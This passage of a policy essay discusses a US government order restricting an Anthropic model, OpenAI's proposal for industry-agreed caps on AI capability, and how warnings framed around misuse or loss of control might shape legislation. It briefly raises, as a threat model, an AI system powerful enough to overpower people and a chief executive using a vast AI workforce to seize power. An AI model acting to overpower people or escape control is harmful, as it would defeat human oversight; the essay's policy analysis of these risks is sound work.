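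Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead the evaluations, because the current plan relies on intelligence and cyber-defense agencies. That would put experienced testers in charge, but the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the order. Courts that could quickly overturn a restriction would be a stronger check on the president.

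The officials were mostly worried about hackers, so people who warn about runaway AI shouldn't get all the blame. The case is better evidence of what can happen when safety measures leave out misuse by the government. But naming that danger might not have changed much, because a government determined to punish Anthropic could have found another reason.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, in which AI companies would restrain one another. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want these companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits can rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as "human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned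 AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

A limit of this kind could reduce both dangers. An AI system only slightly more capable than people would find it harder to overpower them and would give its owner less of an advantage over everyone else. OpenAI also acknowledges the danger from whoever controls AI. Its *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and its *Built for broad benefit* opposes concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals.

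But limiting how smart each AI system is does not limit how many one person can command. A chief executive with the huge AI workforce that Davidson and colleagues describe might not need superintelligence to seize power. An effective agreement would also have to cover how many copies a company runs for its own purposes and who can give them orders.

Enforcement is another difficulty. The companies would have to agree on how to measure capability, and any single measure could miss much of what a model can do or be easy to game. Even with a good measure, each company would be tempted to interpret its results in its own favor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to a similar proposal from Amodei, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself.

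The American framework puts the president's officials in charge, while OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among the companies. Officials can force a company to obey but may abuse that power, and the companies know their models better but profit from releasing them. So that neither the president nor the chief executives decide alone, Congress could turn the companies' limits into law, have independent auditors check them and let courts review any government order to withdraw a model.

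### What would show that framing matters

The experiments on AI warnings measured opinions, and sometimes willingness to sign a petition, but not what lawmakers did afterward. California's SB 53 is weak evidence that framing affects rules. Its opening findings describe risks from malicious uses and malfunctions, and its main rules cover little else. But legislators may have chosen the rules first and written the findings to match.

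Researchers could test the framings directly by randomly giving legislative staff who draft laws one of three briefings on the same AI system, covering misuse by its controllers, loss of control, or both. Each person would then draft rules for the system. Reviewers who didn't know which briefing a person had read could record which wrongdoers the draft covered, who could enforce it, and whether it gave anyone new power without a check.
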